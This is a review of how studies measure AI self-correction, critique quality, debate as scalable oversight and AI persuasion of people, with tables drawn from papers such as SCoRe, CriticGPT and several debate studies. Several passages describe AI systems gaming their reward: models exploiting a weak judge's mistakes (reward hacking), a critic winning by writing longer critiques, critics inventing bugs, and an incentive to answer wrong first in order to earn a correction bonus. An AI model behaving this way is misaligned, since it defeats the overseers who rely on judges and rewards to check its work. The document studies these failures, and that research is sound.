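Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used a method called SCoRe to try to train the self-correction that prompts had failed to bring out. They tested versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems and reported helpful and harmful changes separately, as shares of all problems.

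| Training | First answers right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Imitating repaired answers | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

The third row shows why both helpful and harmful changes need to be counted. That model had learned to leave its answers unchanged, so counting only harmful changes would rank it first, ahead of SCoRe. Because its first answers were better, it even finished with a higher score than the model in the second row, which gained 1.8 points from revision.

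The paper's headline result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The 1.2 figure slightly understates the improvement in fixing, since SCoRe started with fewer wrong answers to fix. SCoRe corrected 14.5% of its initially wrong answers, against 9.7% for the untrained model, and changed 2.3% of its initially right answers to wrong ones, against 30%.

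Training a model to revise is awkward because getting the first answer right and then copying it out earns full marks. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning drifted towards this solution. They therefore added a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

bonus = α × (second answer's score − first answer's score)

The bonus is α times the change in score from the first answer to the second, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. It therefore rewards correcting a wrong answer and penalises spoiling a right one. With the recommended α above 1, a model could earn more by getting its first answer wrong and fixing it (1 + α) than by being right both times (2), although the training also penalises straying too far from the starting model. Net accuracy change has the same weakness as a measure of self-correction, because a worse first answer leaves more room to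 improve.

There is little sign that this happened. SCoRe's first answers improved by 7.4 points on the maths problems and fell by 1.3 points on a programming test. Still, the fairest comparison is with a model trained only to answer once, which got 61.8% of the maths problems right on its first attempt. SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revising solutions with generating new ones. They allowed 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote. Using all 32 on fresh attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 on fresh attempts and 16 on revising them raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that SCoRe's revisions helped more than extra attempts, at least when the limit is on the number of solutions rather than on the amount of text the model has to read.

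### Where revision helps now

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had five models revise their answers to 1,025 college-level materials science questions without special training in revision. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, don't reason at length before answering. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 points. A plain count of changed answers would have been more than 950, including about 400 cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

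Combining these totals with the published accuracies shows that 3,451 of the 5,125 first answers were right. The loss rate was therefore 9.9% and the correction rate 13.9%. Because there were about two right answers for every wrong one, the correction rate had to be about twice the loss rate to keep accuracy the same. This helps explain why accuracy fell most on the easy questions (2.6 points) and least on the hard ones (1.1 points).

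Zhang and colleagues looked at correct answers that became wrong after revision and traced 69.6% of them to false criticism, in which the model found fault with a correct solution and changed it. This happened to about 238 answers, slightly more than the total number that revision improved. Letting the models run Python code worked better than asking them to review their own work, and raised accuracy for four of the five models. The experiment doesn't cover models that check their work as they reason, which now include most of the strongest ones.

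Revision has worked better where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* gave five models satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver must mark each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. After revision, the share of puzzles solved rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

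The study didn't test whether trying again would have done as well, but we can calculate a rough limit. If one attempt solves a share *a* of the puzzles, two equally good attempts can solve at most 1 − (1 − *a*)² of them, even if a perfect checker picks the better one. For DeepSeek that limit is 95%, so a second attempt might have matched its revisions. For Mistral it is about 57%, well below the 65% it reached by revising, so one more attempt could not have matched its revisions. The two methods still wouldn't use equal computation, because the revision prompt included an instruction to work through every clause. A short program could also do that checking with very little computation.

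The same study covered 23 kinds of reasoning problem from a test called BBEH. Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations. Gains tended to be larger on the kinds that two other models had rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) or more demanding of reasoning (0.54). A weak first prompt may explain some of this pattern. On the open-ended questions, the first prompt asked for an exact short answer, while the revision prompt also asked for reasoning. A model that starts reasoning only on its second attempt will gain most on the problems that most require it.

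#### Revision rates in a word game

In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. The study recorded how often each model replaced its first clue and how many points the clues earned before and after revision.

| Model | Clues replaced | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.0% | 1.20 | 1.29 |
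| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.2% | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Mistral Large | 47.8% | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.4% | 1.89 | 2.07 |

The researchers suggest that developers could treat an unusually high revision rate as a sign that a prompt needs adjusting, but only Haiku's results support this. Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved, so a high rate is at most a reason to check the scores.

#### Revising many attempts at once

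*Refining Over Resampling* combines revision with voting. A model writes eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, and takes a majority vote. On 500 competition maths problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved less, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

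Both methods start from eight solutions, but the one with revision uses 104 responses in total, while the other uses only the original eight. The researchers acknowledge that the budgets are unequal but argue that extra attempts add little because they mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. On one set of competition problems, 32 attempts contained only about 2.5 distinct approaches on average. This makes it less likely that 104 fresh attempts would have closed the gap for the small model, but nobody tested this. For the larger model, a gain of 2.6 points with 13 times as many responses is weak evidence that revising beats resampling.

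The critiques contributed little. Without the critique step, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%, so critiques account for 2.4 points of its 28.6-point gain. Before the vote, corrections to individual solutions did more harm than good for some models in some rounds.

### Four measures of a critique

One worked example in *Refining Over Resampling* shows several things a researcher could count. The model had found the right answer to a geometry problem, 28°, by a faulty argument. Its critique said the argument overlooked a right angle, which the problem doesn't mention, and proposed an equation that would make the answer −34°. The model then wrote a better argument and arrived at 28° again. The critique reported a flaw, the argument did have a flaw (though a different one), and the model revised it, but the answer didn't improve.

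Studies of critique use four main measures, and each can rise without the work getting better.

| Measure | What else can raise it |
|---|---|
| Flaws reported | Invented flaws |
| Flaws that are real | Trivial flaws |
| Revisions made | Obeying bad criticism |
| Revisions that improve the work | A second attempt that would have succeeded anyway |

#### Flaws reported and flaws that are real

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a text. Those who saw up to eight critiques written by a model reported about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws reported also rose. The model wrote critiques on demand, even when a summary was perfect.

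To find out whether the extra flaws were real, the researchers used summaries whose writers had planted a flaw. People with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. The writers also judged the other flaws that people reported, and accepted 71% of those reported with help and 73% of those reported without. Help raised the number of valid flaws reported per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

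This check covered only the deliberately misleading summaries. For ordinary summaries, the conclusion that people find 50% more flaws is based on a count. On summaries written by the model, help raised the share that people criticised from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, or seeing eight ready-made complaints may have made people harsher.

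McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) planted flaws on a larger scale in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, which created an answer key. The researchers used this material to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code, and it caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

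A critic can also catch more bugs simply by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a known bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or an invented bug. They measured this trade-off using a search procedure that could favour longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training a model. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and invented fewer.

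The two kinds of error need separate scores because they can offset each other. McAleese and colleagues describe one critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two minor but accurate complaints. The first is arguably more useful, despite its error. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) rates how much of a critique is correct separately from how strongly it counts against the position. Under its rules, a critique that only nitpicks can be entirely correct but still weak.

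#### Preference ratings

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They compared critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them, and were told to favour accurate, thorough and concise ones. The result shows that these contractors usually found CriticGPT's critiques more helpful, but not that the critiques were more truthful. On the same kind of code, CriticGPT made more trivial complaints and invented more bugs than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preferences, and they found that raters agreed with one another more when shown a description of a known bug.

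Reading a critique may also change how someone judges the work. CriticGPT reviewed a large number of ChatGPT training examples, each rated "flawless" by one person. When it reported a problem, someone else read the example and the critique, and in 24% of these cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When other people re-rated "flawless" examples without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably did pick out worse examples, but persuasion may explain part of the gap. Asking people to re-rate the examples it picked out, without seeing its critiques, would separate the two effects.

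CriticGPT was meant to produce better training data and so better models. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether it did, because that would have meant collecting data and training models both with and without the critic. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, and noted that a critic's consistent biases could undermine the benefit.

#### Feedback to 20,000 reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) measured both how often reviewers revised their reviews and how readers rated the revisions. At ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews received AI feedback aimed at common faults such as vagueness, about an hour after they were submitted. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback, and 27% of those who received it updated their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the updated reviews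 as more informative.

The 27% is a revision count. Some reviewers would have edited their reviews anyway, so the effect of the feedback is the difference between this revision rate and the rate for the randomly chosen reviews that received none. The study takes the count as a sign that many reviewers found the feedback helpful, but a reviewer might also make a change to satisfy the organisers or to get the task over with.

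The blinded ratings are better evidence that the revisions were improvements, because the readers couldn't favour a version just for being the revised one. But the updated reviews were longer, which can make a review seem more informative. The ratings cover only people who chose to revise, so they don't show what would happen if a conference made revision compulsory. They also don't show whether the reviews judged the papers more accurately, since a review can explain a mistaken objection clearly.

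#### Scoring a critique by the correction

Because critiques have no answer key, *RealCritic* (2025) scores each one by checking the solution corrected with its help against the problem's known answer. This avoids relying on readers' opinions of the critique. The test uses five sets of maths problems and three of multiple-choice questions. It covers models that criticise their own solutions, criticise other models' solutions, or do so over several rounds. A critique that points out invented or trivial flaws gets no credit unless it leads to a right answer.

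The method can credit a critique for an improvement it didn't cause, since a model may ignore a useless critique, solve the problem again and get it right. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one, therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The second condition reintroduces a judgment about quality. A more direct test is to have the same model revise without a critique and compare the results. When Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, critique-guided revisions were better only if the model first chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques seemed to work at least as well.

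Correction scores also depend on which model does the revising. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) used writing tasks to measure separately how good a critique looked, how closely the writer model followed it, and how much the text improved. Larger critics wrote critiques that scored higher when judged alone, but writers didn't reliably follow them more closely or improve their text more. When different writers received identical critiques, the larger writers followed them better and gained more. A correction score therefore describes a critic and a writer together, and a developer should measure it with the model that will do the revising.

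*EnGRICH* (2026) adds a revision test, on the grounds that comparing a critique with a reference critique can't fully show whether anyone could act on it. The test compares direct answering with a procedure that samples several candidates, selects among them and edits the result. Any gain could come from the sampling and selection as well as from the critique, so the test has the same equal-computation problem as the self-correction studies.

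For open-ended work, some researchers count the revisions that made answers worse as well as those that improved them. *CriticGen* (2026) reports that its model's revisions improved answers in 73.2% of cases, left them unchanged in 20.1% and made them worse in 6.7%. Mistral-7B's revisions improved 56.7% and worsened 27.4%. The paper also combines the improved and unchanged cases into a "non-degradation rate", on which a model that never revised anything would score 100%. The three separate figures are more useful, but each comparison uses the same criterion that guided the revision, and an answer rewritten to satisfy one criterion may get worse on another.

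A critique's word count is no more reliable a measure of its quality than the number of flaws it lists. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained critics to help a model repair web pages. For critics trained with the paper's own method, pages revised after the shortest critiques scored 38.5 on average, while those revised after the longest scored 54.0. Critics trained in other ways showed a weaker link between critique length and page quality, or no consistent link. The study didn't control critique length, so even the stronger link doesn't show that asking for longer critiques would produce better pages.

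## Measuring debate by wins and by the judge's accuracy

In debate, two opponents argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either debater picks one of the answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed. In most studies, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

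### Wins, Elo ratings and accuracy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, defined measures that several later studies adopted. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters argue each question twice and swap sides. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns a debater's results against many opponents into one number. A debater rated *D* points above its opponent should win this often:

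expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer.

Win rates and Elo ratings depend only on what the judge chose, so a researcher can calculate them without an answer key. Accuracy requires one. This makes wins an attractive training target for questions that nobody can yet answer, but a win rate on its own says nothing about accuracy. Let *u* be the share of debates a debater wins when it argues for the right answer, and *v* the share it wins when it argues for the wrong one. The judge is right whenever the debater wins the first kind or loses the second, so:

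win rate = (u + v)/2

judge accuracy = (u + 1 − v)/2

| Wins when arguing the right answer | Wins when arguing the wrong answer | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, debaters should improve more at defending right answers than wrong ones as they gain skill, and training them to win should raise the judge's accuracy even though the training doesn't reward accuracy.

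### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues tested debate with comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which software checked against the text. The researchers made 20 debaters out of four language models, for example by having a model draft several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Debaters won more often when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their Elo rating. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

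The effect was smaller in a broader test with nine sets of questions, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. When everyone had the same information, the debaters differed less in both Elo rating and the judge's accuracy. Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro pick the best of four drafts seemed to raise its Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. The study had only five debaters, too few to measure the trend precisely.

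Neither study trained a model to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model on debates against itself, using a judge's confidence as the reward. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A second copy, trained as a consultant, convinced the judge 36% of the time before training and about half the time after, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

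Arnesen and colleagues also trained the judge to be less agreeable, which made consultancy a fairer comparison. They report that the AI judge in the Khan study had sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer in half its cases and wins 90% overall, it must win at least 80% of the cases where it is wrong, so the judge can be at most 60% accurate. Part of the fall in accuracy under persuasive consultants therefore followed directly from their high win rate.

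The 4-point gain doesn't show that refutation works. Averaged over training, judges were 68% accurate with one consultant, 72% when the researchers combined separate verdicts on consultants for each side, 75% when the judge read both consultants together, and 77% in debate. So 7 points of debate's 9-point lead over consultancy came from hearing both sides, and only 2 came from letting the sides respond to each other. Training did teach debaters to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

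### Two conditions for a gain

A judge who can't read the story may benefit from debate just because the debaters quote it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that benefit by showing the judge the whole problem. One model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles that software can mark.

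They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Accuracy would overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. If 74% of solutions are right, such a judge is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%. The last two columns of the table come from a review of cases where the judge's verdict was correct, and show how often the judge did its own checking.

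| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

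Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and neither held for the last two, so the results can't show whether each is necessary. The researchers also acknowledge that general ability might explain the difference between the two groups. The size of the gain depends on the prompt as well, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

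Where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. A judge is useful because the critic may be untrustworthy, but this experiment didn't test that, because it didn't include training that could have taught critics to exploit the judge. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit, so one independent critique helped as much as a full debate.

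### What happens when wins become the reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the trained model's reward was the share of votes accepting it. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution and earned the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

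Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The 2-point difference between the peaks with and without a critic understates the critic's benefit, because a developer with no answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and might train well past that point.

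The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic that suddenly wins nearly every problem is therefore a warning sign, even though it was rewarded for winning.

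### Accuracy compared with what?

A judge who is 76% accurate after a debate may have been just as accurate before it. Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy without help, which is needed to show an improvement, and their accuracy after a simpler procedure, which is needed to credit debate in particular.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
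| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In Khan's study, human judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than with no help, but only 10 points more accurate than with consultancy. The judges couldn't read the stories, so they had little information without help. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But when they had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than alone. On those questions, the weakest judge did better alone.

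#### People who answered before the debate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims were true, and recorded their answers before and after each session. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debate sessions and one side in 448 consultancy sessions. Readers can reconstruct the counts from the published percentages and group sizes.

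| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 283 (63.2%) | 275 (61.4%) |
| Answers changed | 117 (26.1%) | 164 (36.6%) |
| Wrong to right | 74 | 79 |
| Right to wrong | 43 | 85 |
| Final answers right | 314 (70.1%) | 269 (60.0%) |

Consultancy changed more answers than debate, so it would rank as more effective by a count of changes, but only debate raised accuracy. The correction rates were almost the same, 45% for debate and 46% for consultancy. Debate's whole advantage came from people abandoning fewer right answers, with a loss rate of 15% compared with 31% for consultancy.

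The choice of baseline also changes who seems to benefit. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics, which compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Relative to their own first answers, the two groups gained 6.9 and 7.0 points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy looks larger in the mainstream group because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy by 7.5 points.

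Consultancy did badly partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Final answers were right 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If people had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, consultancy would have matched debate. In the 2024 Kenton study, models that could choose their side chose the right answer on 84–88% of text questions, and judges were at least about as accurate with a consultant as in the equivalent debate. But when the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate. A consultant assigned a side at random is a reasonable stand-in for an adviser who may be deceptive, but it makes debate look better than it would in comparison with an adviser who is usually right.

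Rahman and colleagues also report Brier scores of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence was barely informative after debate and misleading after consultancy. However, a 0-to-100 confidence rating isn't quite a probability, and some people may have used the scale differently.

#### Starting below chance

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on little-known scientific and technical topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The questions had two options, so the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by 8.7 points, more than half of the 16.3-point gain from debate. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 53 finished with the right answer, and random guessing would produce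 at least that many right answers about 9% of the time. This is decent evidence that debate can dislodge misconceptions, but weak evidence that it leaves people able to recognise the truth.

Accuracy on related questions also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper says the benefit carried over to these questions, but its own significance test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of that. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

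Debate can also be compared with cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. So even if debate beats consultancy, it may not be the best choice for a weak judge.

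### Models that debate one another

A different procedure, also called debate, has no judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, and the majority answer becomes the final answer. The right baseline is a vote on the first answers, because voting improves accuracy without any discussion. If five models each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority is right 68% of the time.

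*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Single answer | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate, then vote | Five rounds, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate look helpful compared with a single answer but harmful compared with a vote. For Qwen, the harm comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead.

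#### Why debate might add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of a gain with a mathematical model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five identical debaters has an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and gives the right answer with a probability of 60%. After each round, every debater adds one ball for each of the five answers, including its own. On average three of the five are right, so the expected share of "right" balls is:

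(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 60%

In any one debate, the share could rise to 73% or fall to 40%, but its expected value stays the same. The share is therefore a martingale. The Martingale Score is based on the same property, though here it means that the debaters make no progress on average.

The group can still lose accuracy if discussion leads all five debaters to the same answer. The vote can then no longer correct individual mistakes, and its accuracy falls from 68% back to 60%.

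The proof needs two assumptions. Each debater's belief must equal the average belief of those it hears from, which is true of identical models that all read one another. Debaters must also update only by counting answers, so a sound argument carries no more weight than a bad one. The second assumption is the one in dispute. People expect debate to help because the reasons for right answers are better. Since the theorem assumes that reasons make no difference, only experiments can show whether they do.

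Choi and colleagues plotted average accuracy over successive rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat, which fits the theorem. On the arithmetic test, though, debate seems to have lowered Qwen's accuracy. Its final vote after five rounds was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single answer. Telling debaters to keep any answer that matched the previous majority raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, about level with the plain vote. Preserving every right answer raised its five-round average to 82.9%, but this required the answer key, as the early self-correction methods did.

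#### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three models, mixing stronger and weaker ones, on three sets of questions. They also used a vote on first answers as the baseline. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 combinations and rose in nine. It fell for every group on everyday knowledge and for seven on MMLU, but rose for six on school maths. The largest fall was 12 points, for one Llama and two weaker Mistral models on MMLU, though the same group gained 3.8 points on maths. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because each test had only 100 questions, repeated five times.

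Wynn and colleagues found that individual answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two shared it. These debaters gave their reasoning, unlike the scripted peers, who only stated answers, but this evidently didn't protect a lone model that was right. Telling models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't reliably reduce the harmful changes. All three models were small and are now old, so the results are better evidence of how such discussions can fail than of how often current models' discussions do.

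#### Replies from 2026

Later papers mostly accept the theorem and change one of its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debaters state their confidence and take each other's into account. If confidence tends to be higher for right answers, expected correctness rises with each round. The paper also makes the first answers more diverse, which improves the starting odds but doesn't change the effect of discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to assess the discussion privately before answering, and proves that accuracy rises if those assessments favour the truth. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives each forecasting model different evidence, so that each can learn something new from the others.

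*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the Choi theorem with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues. Under Hu's theorem, an answer strongly consistent with the truth makes right answers more likely in the next round, and debate can beat the vote under further conditions. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because good answers attract support through their content in Hu's model but only through their number in Choi's.

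Whether debate improves on a vote seems to depend on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) ran the same procedure on two small models. Qwen2.5-3B hardly improved on the vote, as the Choi theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B beat the vote in round after round. Two models are too few to establish that newer models generally benefit, but the result does show that debate can beat a vote.

### Winning when there is no right answer

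Researchers can count wins on subjective questions, but they can't measure the judge's accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. They first asked each debater for its view using several wordings of each question, and dropped questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording.

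All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view. The paper cites this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge had strong leanings. When both debaters spoke at the same time in each round, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, compared with about 58% for coin tosses. If the debaters' views resembled the judge's, as they might for models with similar training, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the side the judge preferred. Having each model argue both sides corrects its overall win rate for this, but not the comparison between how it does when arguing for its own view and when arguing against it. A cleaner test would have two models with opposite views argue for the same side before the same judge.

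When debaters took turns, the second speaker also won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, it preferred those that went against the writer's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. The models therefore won more often with arguments that another model considered worse. A win rate on subjective questions doesn't separate the debater's skill from the judge's opinion or the speaking order.

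## Measuring how AI persuasion changes people's beliefs

In most persuasion experiments, a person hears one side from an AI and the researcher measures how far that person moves towards it, whereas a debate judge hears both sides and has to choose an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a persuasion experiment of this kind in 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

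Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups should have started out alike on average. The difference between their final ratings therefore measures the effect of the conversation. If agreement ended at 60 in one group and 51 in the other, the effect would be 9 points, close to the study's average of 9.4. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

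Beliefs often change in the control group too. In one comparison in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), the misinformation score fell by 0.34 in the treated group and by 0.11 in the control group.

A control group is especially important when the AI always argues against the participant's starting view, as it did in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). Someone who answers 80 one minute and 70 the next will then seem to have been persuaded, even if the argument had no effect. Moore and colleagues therefore had a control group discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. They also asked for a rating after every message. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, about half had ratings that hardly changed, while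 the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back, so the average change describes neither group well.

Researchers use different controls, so the effects they report are not directly comparable. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared a debunking conversation with both an irrelevant conversation and a list of information, which helps separate the effect of talking from the effect of reading facts. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues gave the control group information cards that also argued for one side. People who talked about health supplements with a model were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read the cards. This shows only that the model had less effect than the cards, not that it had no effect.

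### The case for measuring movement

The right way to measure a persuader's power is by how far people's beliefs move, whether or not the new beliefs are better. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy proposals. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it matched but did not outperform debaters who had received extra coaching.

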